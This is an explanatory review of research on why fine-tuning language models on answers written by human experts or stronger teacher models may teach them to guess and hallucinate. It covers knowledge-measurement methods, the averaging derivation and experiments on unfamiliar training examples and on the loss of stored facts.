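# Fine-tuning on answers from stronger models and human experts as a cause of hallucination

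## How fine-tuning answers are written and how a model's knowledge is measured

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the stage of training in which a language model, already trained on a large body of general text, learns to answer requests by reproducing example answers. Some of those answers contain facts that the model cannot produce by itself. OASST1, a public training set, has one such answer to the prompt "what is dark matter", in which a volunteer correctly wrote that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, about this figure in five differently worded questions and sampled two answers to each. All ten answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. Fine-tuning on the volunteer's answer would train the model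 to write a true number that it does not appear to have learned. Several researchers suspect that training on many such examples makes a model more prone to hallucination, meaning a false factual claim stated as if true.

### From general text to answers

During pre-training a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary documents. The result is a base model, and it is an awkward thing to question. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that it may answer, or may carry on with further questions, or may remark that this is an important question, since all three follow questions in real text. SFT keeps the objective and changes the documents. Each training example now pairs a prompt $x$ with a target $y$, the answer that the student (the model under training) has to reproduce. For a target of $n$ tokens the loss is

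$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights and $p_\theta$ for the probability it gives to the target's next token, given the prompt and the target so far. Training adjusts the weights to make this sum smaller. A token that the student already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a token at 0.02 adds about 3.9, so the pressure to change is greatest where the target is most surprising to the student. A surprising token may be an unusual turn of phrase, or it may be the "85" in the answer about dark matter. The formula has no term for truth, and none for whether the student had any basis for the token.

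### Who writes the targets

People wrote the fine-tuning answers for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors as annotators, the people who write or grade training answers. They chose contractors who agreed with the researchers' judgements, handled sensitive prompts well and recognised sensitive content. None of the criteria tested knowledge of a subject. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set held about 13,000 prompts, most of them also written by annotators, and the student, GPT-3, went through it 16 times. Its loss on held-out examples stopped improving after the first pass, but people preferred answers from the versions trained for longer. The researchers told annotators to prioritise helpfulness over truthfulness when producing the training data, then reversed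 that priority for the final evaluation.

Volunteers wrote OASST1, with more than 13,500 taking part across the whole project. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that writing a reply as the assistant often required outside research. Under the project's guidelines, volunteers were to present only information that credible sources confirm and not dodge questions. When ranking replies, they were to place an admission of ignorance below a correct answer and above an incorrect one. These rules are sensible for making a dataset accurate, but they also mean that volunteers could often look things up, while a model trained on their replies would later have to answer from its weights alone.

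The guidelines forbade volunteers to supply information that the assistant has no access to, such as the current weather. Volunteers could follow this rule for the weather, but they couldn't tell which facts a particular model's weights lacked, especially if the model didn't exist yet. Becker and colleagues, for example, trained Qwen 3 and OLMo 3, both released in 2025, on answers that volunteers had written by 2023.

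The other common source of answers is a stronger model, called the teacher. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to expand them into 52,000 new instructions with answers, for under $500. They then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on the result. Köpf and colleagues (2023) noted that most openly available instruction data was already generated by models, and that even datasets with prompts from real people, such as Vicuna's, used answers from a model. In a blind comparison judged by five of its own authors, Alpaca won 90 comparisons against its teacher and lost 89. Yet Taori and colleagues found that it hallucinated often, even compared with the teacher. For example, it answered that the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced as capital in 1974. They did not report what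 LLaMA answered before the fine-tuning, so the example cannot show that the training caused the error.

Neither the human experts nor the teacher models that write fine-tuning answers normally know what the student model knows. A person sees only a prompt and a text box. A teacher model learned from different data, and Goldberg argues that a public base model probably holds a different set of facts from the OpenAI model whose answers it copies. The knowledge gap is the difference between what the writer of an answer knows and what the student knows. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to measure honesty by comparing a model's output with its belief, but concluded that they had no way to infer the belief. Researchers can, however, question the base model before fine-tuning and see what it answers.

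### Testing whether a model knows a fact

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) describes SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), the most detailed procedure for measuring a model's knowledge with short-answer questions. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, on questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from entries in the Wikidata database. Each entry links a subject to an object, and a template turns it into a question such as "Where was [person] born?".

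Gekhman and colleagues put four solved questions of the same type before each test question, because a base model needs some indication that a short answer should follow. The choice of those four changes the answer, so they repeated the test with ten different random sets. For each set they took one greedy answer, in which the model always picks its most probable token, and sixteen answers sampled at temperature 0.5, which can include less probable tokens. This gave 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly. They sorted each fact into one of four categories by the fractions of greedy and sampled answers that were correct, written $P_{\text{Correct}}$ at $T=0$ and at $T>0$.

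| Category | Greedy answers (10) | Sampled answers (160) | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HighlyKnown | All correct | No condition | "Who founded Science of Mind?" Always Ernest Holmes. |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct, not all | No condition | "What is the capital of Toledo District?" Sometimes Punta Gorda, sometimes Belmopan. |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | "What kind of work does Scott McGrew do?" Greedy answers include film director and actor; journalist, the right answer, turns up among the samples. |
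| Unknown | None correct | None correct | "Where is Benedict located?" Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas, but never Hubbard County. |

A fact counts as "known" if the model gets it right even once in 170 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues reason that a model which sometimes gives the right answer must hold some association with the fact. The test can also label a fact unknown when the model knows it. When they inspected 100 answers that had failed the exact match, 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the right answer and 4 were correct at a broader or narrower level of detail. The Benedict question is also ambiguous, because several American states have a Benedict. A model could know about the one in Hubbard County, Minnesota, and still have no reason to pick it.

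SLiCK's Unknown label holds up well where it could be checked. After fine-tuning on other questions, the student answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. In a simpler method, the model is shown the reference answer and asked whether it is true. When both methods marked the same share of questions as unknown, the student later answered many more of the simpler method's unknowns correctly. Using fewer than ten sets of solved examples made SLiCK's label worse. The full procedure takes 170 model runs per question, or more than 15 million for the whole dataset, which partly explains why ordinary training pipelines skip it.

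A model that fails to state a fact may still have stored it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures storage and recall separately. It counts a fact as encoded if the model supplies it in more than half of its gradable answers when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. It counts a fact as known only if the model passes the same threshold without the passage on each of four questions, two phrasings in each direction. For example, a model might correctly say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts, yet could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. The encoded share is probably higher than it would be for facts in general, because these all come from Wikipedia, which training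 pipelines favour.

By that standard, many of SLiCK's WeaklyKnown facts would not count as known, and some of its Unknown facts may be stored in the weights. "Unknown" is best read as meaning that the base model fails to produce the fact when asked repeatedly in varied ways. The model may still give a consistent answer. When asked about dark matter, Qwen3-4B-Base gave the same wrong figure ten times out of ten.

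### Checking a long answer

Exact matching fails for paragraph-length answers because a paragraph can be right about one thing and wrong about another. The usual remedy is to break the answer into atomic claims, which are single statements that can be checked separately. Becker and colleagues extracted 64,301 such claims from 3,467 OASST1 answers, or between 18 and 19 per answer. They set aside the 38% of claims that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions and general reasoning, but kept knowledge that an answer uses without stating, such as the number of lines and syllables in a haiku.

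They then tested the remaining claims against the base model. A second model, gpt-5-mini, wrote five questions about each claim. The base model answered each question twice, and gpt-5-mini judged whether each answer confirmed the claim, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get a confirming answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The rule requires two confirmations because one question might give the answer away, and it allows two contradictions because a vague question can have several valid answers.

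This method is less precise than SLiCK. One claim from an OASST1 answer is that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. All five questions about it asked for both the city and the year. Nine of the ten answers gave the right year, but three named the wrong city, so the claim failed. A nearly identical claim about the move from Kraków passed. About a fifth of the claims tested failed, 8,199 in all. Of these, 1,575 failed because too few answers counted as confirmation, even though none contradicted the claim. Another test needs less computation and uses the probability that the student assigns to the words of the claim, but Becker and colleagues object that this probability changes with phrasing and position.

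Checking claims against the world is a separate operation, and the common standard for it is FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023. A language model splits a generated text into atomic claims, a search retrieves passages relevant to each, and a model decides whether the passages support the claim. An answer's score is the share of its claims that are supported, and a system's score is the average over its answers. Becker and colleagues count a refusal as fully supported, which can raise the average. A system that writes one biography with 6 of 10 claims supported and declines to write a second scores 80%, although only 60% of its claims were supported. Becker and colleagues also report the score with refusals excluded.

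A claim can be "supported" without being "known" to a model, as with the 85% figure for dark matter, which is unknown to Qwen3-4B-Base. A claim can also be "known" but not "supported". When asked about a lyric from the Beatles' "Dear Prudence", the same model consistently recalled something false, attributing the lyric to U2's "Beautiful Day" in all ten answers.

### Three errors under one name

Studies of hallucination count different things. A fine-tuned model may give a false answer to a question that the base model could never answer, such as the one about Benedict. In that case the model has lost no knowledge, and its error is answering instead of abstaining (declining to answer or admitting that it does not know).

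The fine-tuned model may also give a false answer to a question that it used to get right, as PaLM 2-S would if it stopped naming Ernest Holmes. Only testing the model before and after training can reveal this. Gekhman and colleagues designed their study to detect such errors. They removed any overlap of subjects and objects between training and test questions, so that facts unknown at the start would stay unknown. A fall in test accuracy then comes mostly from questions the base model could answer, and they found such a fall once the model had memorised enough Unknown facts. Alpaca's error about Tanzania could be of either type, because nobody recorded the base model's answer.

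The remaining error is unfaithfulness to a text supplied in the prompt. A summary that adds a detail missing from the article makes this error even if the detail is true and the model knows it. Ouyang and colleagues measured this error when they reported that InstructGPT hallucinated in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A reader commenting on Goldberg's essay confused it with the other two, citing the InstructGPT results, in which SFT models invent less than base models, as evidence against the idea that SFT encourages hallucination. But Goldberg had limited the argument to knowledge-seeking questions, which the model must answer from memory, and had excluded tasks grounded in a supplied text.

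### Four views of the cause

Goldberg argues that copying a better-informed author teaches a model to guess, because training pushes it towards the answer whether or not it has anything to base the answer on. A rival explanation is that learning new facts disturbs facts the model already held. Some researchers who study distillation, in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs or probabilities, argue that the student picks up the teacher's confidence without the extra information that justified it. Others think fine-tuning answers play a minor part, and attribute most hallucination to the statistics of pre-training and to tests that score a wrong guess no lower than "I don't know".

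## The view that copying a better-informed author teaches a model to guess

The argument that copying leads to guessing predates ChatGPT. Leo Gao (2021) made it about behaviour cloning in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to train a system from an expert's example, since it only makes the expert's recorded actions more probable. SFT is behaviour cloning applied to text. Gao was concerned that the expert and the system rarely know the same things. A person who knows a lot about everyday matters seldom asks about them, so the records contain few such questions, and a model that copies them asks just as seldom while knowing less. Where the person relied on a fact, the model has to fill in a value, and it then acts as confidently as the person who had observed the fact.

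Developers could try to put everything the expert knew into the prompt, but much of what people know in an exchange goes unspoken. If the developers leave something out, the model will guess at it and give no sign that it is guessing. The expert and the model can also differ in skill, not just in the facts they know. Gao imagined a calculator that costs a little to use. A person who is good at mental arithmetic would rarely use it, and a model that copies this person would use it just as rarely, even if the model is much worse at arithmetic.

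Gao wrote that GPT-2 and GPT-3 already had the problem and pointed to the many papers on hallucination, but offered no experiment that separated this cause from others. Gao also counted prompting GPT-3 as a form of behaviour cloning, because the model's pre-training text is full of records of people doing things, so on this view the problem starts before SFT.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chat models in a talk in April 2023. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Schulman described a language model as holding a kind of knowledge graph, a web of linked facts from its training data. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer from this graph. One fine-tuning example might ask for the genre of Star Wars and give "Sci-Fi" as the target. If the model learned this fact in pre-training, the example teaches it to output what it has stored. Another example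 might ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the answer, "Solo", is missing from the graph, this example teaches the model to answer without having the fact stored, even though the target is correct in both cases.

Schulman expected the same problem when another model writes the training answers, as with Alpaca. Training on ChatGPT's answers would teach a smaller model, with a smaller knowledge graph, to follow instructions and also to hallucinate more. Alpaca's frequent hallucinations fit this prediction, but Taori and colleagues did not report how often LLaMA hallucinated before fine-tuning, for comparison.

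In the same month, Goldberg wrote a longer version of the argument, crediting the talk, and divided it into cases. If the model knows the answer to a training question, SFT pushes it to connect question and answer by steps that should also work for other questions. If the model doesn't know the answer, SFT still pushes it to connect the two. It may then memorise that one pair, which Goldberg considers harmless but not very useful. Or it may generalise, in which case it can only learn to produce an answer of the right kind whether or not it knows one. Goldberg calls this teaching the model to lie, and applies the argument to the then-new practice of training public base models on GPT outputs, where the trained model will pick up the GPT model's readiness to answer without the facts behind it.

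All three also described the reverse mismatch, in which a student that knows more than its author can learn not to use what it knows. In Gao's version, the model gathers information, discards it and decides as badly as the person would have. According to The Decoder, Schulman said that training on incorrect answers can cause a model to withhold information. Goldberg said that if a GPT model declined to answer a question, a student trained on its outputs may learn to decline too, even where it knows the answer.

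### Why the best imitator guesses

The claim about guessing follows from the loss function, and the derivation is short. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the target, and $h$ whatever the author knew and the student does not, such as the title of a film or the contents of a web page open in another window. The author writes $y$ with probability $P(y \mid x, h)$. The student sees only $x$, so it has to give one set of probabilities that will serve for every value $h$ might have. Its expected loss is

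$$-\sum_h P(h \mid x) \sum_y P(y \mid x, h)\, \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A loss of this form is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the frequencies with which the targets occur, which gives

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\, P(h \mid x)$$

Gao gives the same result in a footnote, leaving the prompt implicit: the probability of an output is the sum, over all values of $h$, of the output's probability given $h$ times the probability of $h$. One can sample from this distribution by computing the sum and drawing from it, or by drawing a value of $h$ according to its probability and then writing what the author would have written after seeing that value. Both methods give the same distribution of outputs. A student at the lowest possible loss therefore behaves as if it had guessed the missing fact and then written as someone who had looked it up, though it need not carry out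 those two steps internally.

Suppose, for example, that a question asks when a certain woman was born. The student can narrow the answer to ten equally likely years, and the target always gives the right one. The loss on the year is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to the right year.

| How the student divides its probability | Probability of the right year | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
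| Evenly over the ten years | 0.10 | ln 10 = 2.30 |
| 10% on "I don't know", the rest evenly over the years | 0.09 | 2.41 |
| 50% on "I don't know", the rest evenly over the years | 0.05 | ln 20 = 3.00 |
| 90% on "I don't know", the rest evenly over the years | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| All on "I don't know" | 0 | Infinite |

The student's loss rises if it shifts any probability to abstaining, because none of the target answers is an abstention. Its loss is lowest when it names a year at random, which makes it wrong nine times in ten.

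The student is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. It gives each year a probability of 0.1, and each year is correct one time in ten. But every target answer is "She was born in" followed by a year, so the student learns to write those four words with near certainty. By the time it reaches the year, where its probability is split ten ways, the sentence already calls for a specific answer. The reader sees one year stated as fact, and would have to inspect the model's probabilities to see that it had only a 10% chance of being right.

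Adding some honest targets has limited benefit. If annotators wrote "I don't know" for a share $a$ of such questions, and the student cannot tell which ones, it minimizes its loss by abstaining with probability $a$. If $a$ is 0.1, the student abstains on a random tenth of these questions and guesses at the rest. Abstention becomes useful only if it correlates with something the student can detect, such as its own lack of knowledge.

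The same arithmetic applies when the student has more knowledge than the author. Suppose the student has learned every birth year, while the author knows half of them and writes "I don't know" for the rest. If the student cannot predict which years the author knew, its loss is lowest when it puts half its probability on the right year and half on abstaining. It then abstains on half the questions it could have answered correctly.

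*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves a version of the averaging result for distillation from a teacher that has seen a worked solution. The best student reproduces the average of the teacher's predictions across all the solutions the teacher might have seen. Some mismatch always remains, equal to the conditional mutual information between the teacher's next token and the hidden solution, which measures how much the token reveals about the solution given everything the student can see. In the birth-year example it is ln 10, the student's entire loss, and further training cannot reduce it unless the student learns the birth year.

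Gao expected the problem to persist even in superhuman models, since the training objective would still not reward calibration. Measurements by Hossain and colleagues suggest that whether it persists depends on what information the model lacks. They cut off a model's failed attempts at mathematics problems partway and had the model continue either with or without the worked solution. A 1.7-billion-parameter model reached the right answer in 77% of continuations with the solution and 37% without it. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 67% and 50%. The larger model could work out more of the solution's content itself. But no model can work out an arbitrary birth year, so a larger model can close the gap on such facts only by having stored more of them.

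### The same problem in imitation learning

Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents from demonstrations encountered this mismatch before it became prominent in chat models. A human driver sees more of the road than a car's cameras capture, and engineers often train a controller in simulation with full information, then train a less informed one to copy it. Work on these systems also examines what an imitator does after it has guessed.

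*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices, without being given the prize's location, gives each box a probability of one half. This is the averaging formula again, and Ortega and colleagues note that sampling from it amounts to guessing where the prize is and then acting as the expert would. Suppose the model opens box 1. The prize was inside in every record where the expert opened box 1, so the model predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is still one half. The model has treated its own arbitrary choice as evidence about where the prize is, a mistake they call self-delusion.

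In theory, a model can avoid this problem by treating its own actions as interventions, which carry no information about the hidden fact, and learning only from what happens afterwards. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot-machine arms, in which the expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time. An imitator that treated its own past pulls as if the expert had made them settled on a wrong arm in two of three twenty-round runs. It came to favour the best arm in all three runs where it treated its pulls as interventions.

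In text, the tokens a model has already written correspond to the opened box. A student that has guessed 1912 as a birth year will then write what a well-informed author would write about someone born in 1912, perhaps that she was 27 when the Second World War began. Schulman listed continuing an earlier mistake as one way models hallucinate, and self-delusion would explain it. Ortega and colleagues set out the mathematics for language models, but their example is an invented conversation with a fast-food chatbot that keeps changing its answers about the menu. They add that the effect should be small when the surrounding text already reveals most of what the author knew.

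Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied the five-armed game at greater length and compared two ways of training. Off-policy learners train only on the expert's records, while on-policy learners act for themselves during training and are corrected in the situations their own actions lead to. Both get noisy feedback after each pull on whether the arm was right, so a learner could find the correct arm by trying them all. The on-policy learner matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. The off-policy learner matched the expert under some settings, but a slight change to the noise could make it fail completely. When it failed, it picked an arm at random and kept pulling it, and after 2,000 rounds of feedback its accuracy was still at the chance level of one in five. Engineers have noticed similar behaviour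 in self-driving systems, which may repeat the last steering or braking action.

Oddly, when Swamy and colleagues raised the expert's error rate, the off-policy learner succeeded across a wider range of feedback noise. If an expert sometimes pulls the wrong arm, each recorded pull is weaker evidence about which arm is right, so a learner trained on those records becomes confident in its own first choice more slowly. Fine-tuning targets usually resemble the records of an expert who rarely errs, since their writers try to make every statement correct.

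SFT is off-policy in this sense because the student learns from text that somebody else wrote and then has to continue its own. The comparison is limited because the game gives feedback after every pull, while a model answering a factual question from memory gets none before it finishes. Swamy and colleagues found that no method could learn the right arm when the feedback was pure noise, and that every learner chose at random on the first pull, before any feedback. On-policy training might stop a student from building on its guess about the birth year, but it would not supply the year, nor would it teach the student to abstain if the expert always names one. Biographies are harder still, because each sentence may call for another fact that the student lacks. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) covers tasks like this, where the hidden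 information changes partway through, and bounds how far the imitator can fall short of the expert.

### An experiment on unfamiliar examples

The derivation describes a student that has reached the lowest possible loss. Whether a real language model, fine-tuned briefly on a limited set of questions, behaves like this on new questions is a matter for experiment. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, ran the most direct test. Their hypothesis is that a model learns one all-purpose response, a "blind guess", and gives it to every question it cannot answer. In symbols, the guess is

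$$G = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in U} L(P, s_i)$$

Here $U$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target for example $i$, and $L$ is the loss. The formula picks the single distribution over answers that gives the lowest loss across all the unfamiliar examples, regardless of the question. Under SFT, this distribution is how often each target occurs among those examples, which is the averaging formula with the prompt removed.

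Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a Meta base model, on two sets of questions. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D, and TriviaQA contains trivia questions with short answers. To score how unfamiliar each question was, they gave the base model a few solved examples followed by the question. For MMLU, the score was the negative log probability of the correct option. For TriviaQA, they sampled twelve answers and counted the wrong ones. They counted a training question as unfamiliar if its score was above a chosen threshold.

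The MMLU experiment used two training sets. In both, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The correct answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first set, but in the second, half were B and half were C. A student that cannot answer the unfamiliar questions in the second set can still cut its loss on them from ln 4 (1.39) to ln 2 (0.69) by learning that the answer is always B or C. If the hypothesis is right, the student should also favor B and C on new questions that are unfamiliar to it, and only on those.

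On familiar test questions, both students favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the predictions of the student trained on even targets drifted towards 25% for each letter, while the other student's drifted towards 50% B and 50% C. Kang and colleagues plotted the results separately for each correct letter, so the drift cannot come from a test set that happened to favour B and C. An exam question's being unfamiliar doesn't make B or C more likely to be right, so this is good evidence that the second student learned its guesses from the unfamiliar part of its training data.

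For TriviaQA they varied which questions had "I don't know" as the target.

| Targets in training | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
| --- | --- |
| True answers to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| True answers to familiar questions, "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones | "I don't know" more and more often |
| The same number of "I don't know" targets, placed on random questions | A mixture of answers and "I don't know" that did not vary with familiarity |

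The random placement is an important control. It rules out the explanation that the student abstained on unfamiliar questions merely because it had seen the abstention phrase often. When the same number of abstention targets were placed at random, the student abstained regardless of whether it could answer the question, as the birth-year arithmetic predicts for labels that it cannot connect to anything. When the targets were placed on questions it could not answer, it learned the connection and applied it to new questions. The student must therefore carry some usable signal of which questions it can answer, and training on true answers to everything does not train it to use that signal for abstaining.

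Kang and colleagues also report supporting results with another base model, Mistral 7B, and saw similar defaults when they trained with rewards instead of targets. In these supervised experiments, however, they did not fine-tune a student on familiar questions alone. Familiar targets are confident answers too, so a student trained only on these might guess just as freely at whatever it did not know. The experiments therefore show that the targets on unfamiliar examples shape what the student does when it is ignorant, but not that it would guess less without those examples.

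The blind guess is also a simplification, because a student's guesses depend on the question. Asked for a birth year, it will give a year, and the averaging formula allows for this by conditioning on $x$. In the preprint of the same work, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that their model covers entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real ones are partly familiar. Their long-form experiments illustrate this middle ground. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on reference biographies and on plot summaries of films and books, then asked for new ones. On less familiar subjects, the answers kept about the same amount of detail, but more of it was false. Asked about the puppet series *Sam and Friends*, the student described a small, yellow, furry dog living with a boy named Jimmy. It had learned how detailed a plot summary should be, and it supplied that much detail even when it had not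 learned the plot.

### Whether fine-tuning simply teaches the fact

Readers commenting under Goldberg's essay questioned this view. KastanDay took Schulman to mean fine-tuning only the last few layers of a network, which would leave the facts stored in it unchanged. If training adjusts all the weights, those facts change too. A student model shown "Solo" then learns that the film is called *Solo*, just as it would have in pre-training, and isn't being taught to make things up. Another commenter agreed that fine-tuning makes "Solo" a more likely answer the next time the question comes up, and that this is the desired result. A third could not see how training on true answers could teach a model to lie.

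The objection is sound for the question in the training set. It describes what Goldberg called memorising, and nobody disputes that a model will reproduce an example after enough passes over it. But Willison, a software developer and blogger, quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI advising that fine-tuning suits specialised tasks and styles and "is less reliable for factual recall".

But a model that learns one film is called *Solo* does not learn the name of any other film. Users will ask about facts that weren't in the fine-tuning set, and the student can answer only from its pre-training and whatever habits it has picked up. Gekhman and colleagues' student still failed nearly all the Unknown test questions after fine-tuning on other questions. Kang and colleagues' students behaved the same way, giving more wrong answers to unfamiliar test questions even though all their training targets were true.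 The third commenter's puzzle has a similar answer, because training on true targets can still encourage a habit that produces false answers to other questions.

The comparison with pre-training is weaker than the commenters assumed. KastanDay took it as agreed that pre-training does not teach a model to make things up. By Gao's reasoning it does, since the people who wrote ordinary documents also knew things that the model does not. SFT changes the mixture of text. Ordinary text includes people who ask, hesitate or admit ignorance, whereas a typical fine-tuning set has an answer for nearly every question. A model may thus be inclined to guess before SFT and become more so during it, and the argument includes no estimate of how much SFT adds.

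Goldberg claims that the argument "provably holds", unlike other reasons for preferring reinforcement learning, which depend on how training goes in practice. The averaging result is a theorem about which output has the lowest loss when the author knows something that the student does not. To reach a conclusion about hallucination, Goldberg also has to assume that training on unknown facts generalises, and that what the model learns from it is a general readiness to answer. Goldberg acknowledges the first assumption, writing that the model learns to make things up *if* the training succeeds in generalising. No theorem establishes whether it will, or how many unknown facts a training set must contain before it does. A network might memorise each unfamiliar example separately and learn its general behaviour from the familiar ones. Kang and colleagues' results are evidence that the training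 generalises in the way Goldberg feared, at least for a 7-billion-parameter model on short questions.

Commenters paid less attention to Goldberg's other premise, that memorising an unknown fact does no harm. But if fine-tuning can store "Solo" in the weights, as the objectors insist, it does so by changing weights that also help the model recall other facts.

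## The view that learning new facts damages facts already stored

On the view that new facts damage old ones, the harm comes from memorising successfully. If fine-tuning teaches a student that the Han Solo film is called *Solo*, the student may then get wrong another title that it used to get right. The argument about guessing mainly concerned questions the student could never answer, whereas this one concerns questions it could answer before training. If this view is correct, an unknown fact should do no harm until the student learns it.

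### Varying the share of unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-S. They built training sets of equal size with the same mix of 12 question types, such as which music label represents a performer, and gave each set a larger share of Unknown facts than the last. They trained a model on each set for 50 passes, by which point it reproduced every training answer.

Accuracy on new questions fell by up to 14 points as the share of Unknown facts rose. But sets with more Unknown facts also had fewer Known ones, which alone might explain the fall, so Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown examples from each set without replacing them and trained again. With early stopping, which keeps the version of the student that scores best on a separate set of development questions, the deletion made almost no difference. That version came after 5 to 10 passes through the training set.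 After 50 passes, students trained on the full sets did worse than those trained on the filtered sets, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown facts. Students trained only on Known facts lost very little accuracy between early stopping and 50 passes, so long training was not harmful in itself.

The delay occurs because the student learns Unknown facts slowly. By the early stopping point, it had learned most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. A likely reason is that training on one Known example makes the others easier to learn. The student already links the person to the birthplace and only has to learn to give it as a short answer, and one change to the weights can teach this for thousands of questions. Each Unknown fact needs its own new link, and training on other examples does little to build it.

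To measure the relationship, Gekhman and colleagues recorded after every pass how many examples of each kind the student had learned, and fitted a linear formula to its test accuracy in per cent:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $N_{\text{Known}}$ and $N_{\text{Unknown}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples the student has learned, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.86$). It predicts 44.2% accuracy for a student that has learned an entirely Known set and 28.6% for one that has learned an entirely Unknown set. The highest possible accuracy is about 67%, because a third of the test questions are Unknown. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen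 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The models' accuracy on familiar questions outside the training set fell by about 15 points when the set included Unknown facts and held steady when it did not.

Accuracy also fell, by up to 6 points, on question types that never appeared in training. Gekhman and colleagues held out seven of these, including who founded a company and who wrote a book, after discarding types that overlapped with the training questions. The fitted coefficients were +3.2 for Known examples and −3.0 for Unknown ones, with an $R^2$ of 0.95. So learning where an obscure place is can make a student worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the student learns to answer without a basis in what it knows, which is close to Goldberg's argument. Damage to shared weights could spread in the same way, so the result fits both views.

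### Which facts make the best training set

Gekhman and colleagues also trained students on one SLiCK category at a time, and another student on a mix of the categories in their natural proportions. Each cell of the table gives accuracy in per cent, first at early stopping and then after 50 passes.

| Training facts | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
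| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 | 0.6 → 0.7 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 | 1.0 → 1.3 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 17.2 | 0.4 → 2.2 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 6.5 → 12.2 | 0.6 → 3.2 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 14.1 → 14.8 | 1.8 → 2.5 |

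The fall in accuracy from 95.6% at early stopping to 55.8% at the end of training is the most direct evidence for this view. The base model had answered all 2,464 of these questions correctly, and the student got about 980 fewer right at the end than at early stopping. Over the same period it got slightly better at WeaklyKnown questions, where the base model's top-ranked answer had always been wrong. Perhaps the training reordered the model's candidate answers, which would move many right answers out of first place and occasionally move one into it.

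These scores measure hallucination only indirectly, since they count right answers and not false statements. They are a reasonable substitute here because a student that learned from an even mixture of Known and Unknown facts answered every test question, so its failures were not refusals. Exact matching would have rejected some correct answers that were worded differently, but too few to explain a loss of 40 points. We cannot tell from the score whether a lost fact was erased from the weights or is still stored but no longer produced. Gekhman and colleagues count both as hallucination.

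MaybeKnown facts made a better training set than HighlyKnown facts. The student model trained on them did almost as well on HighlyKnown questions and about 10 points better on MaybeKnown ones. Training on facts that a model recalls only some of the time seems to teach it to retrieve other such facts, and facts it always recalls give it little practice at this.

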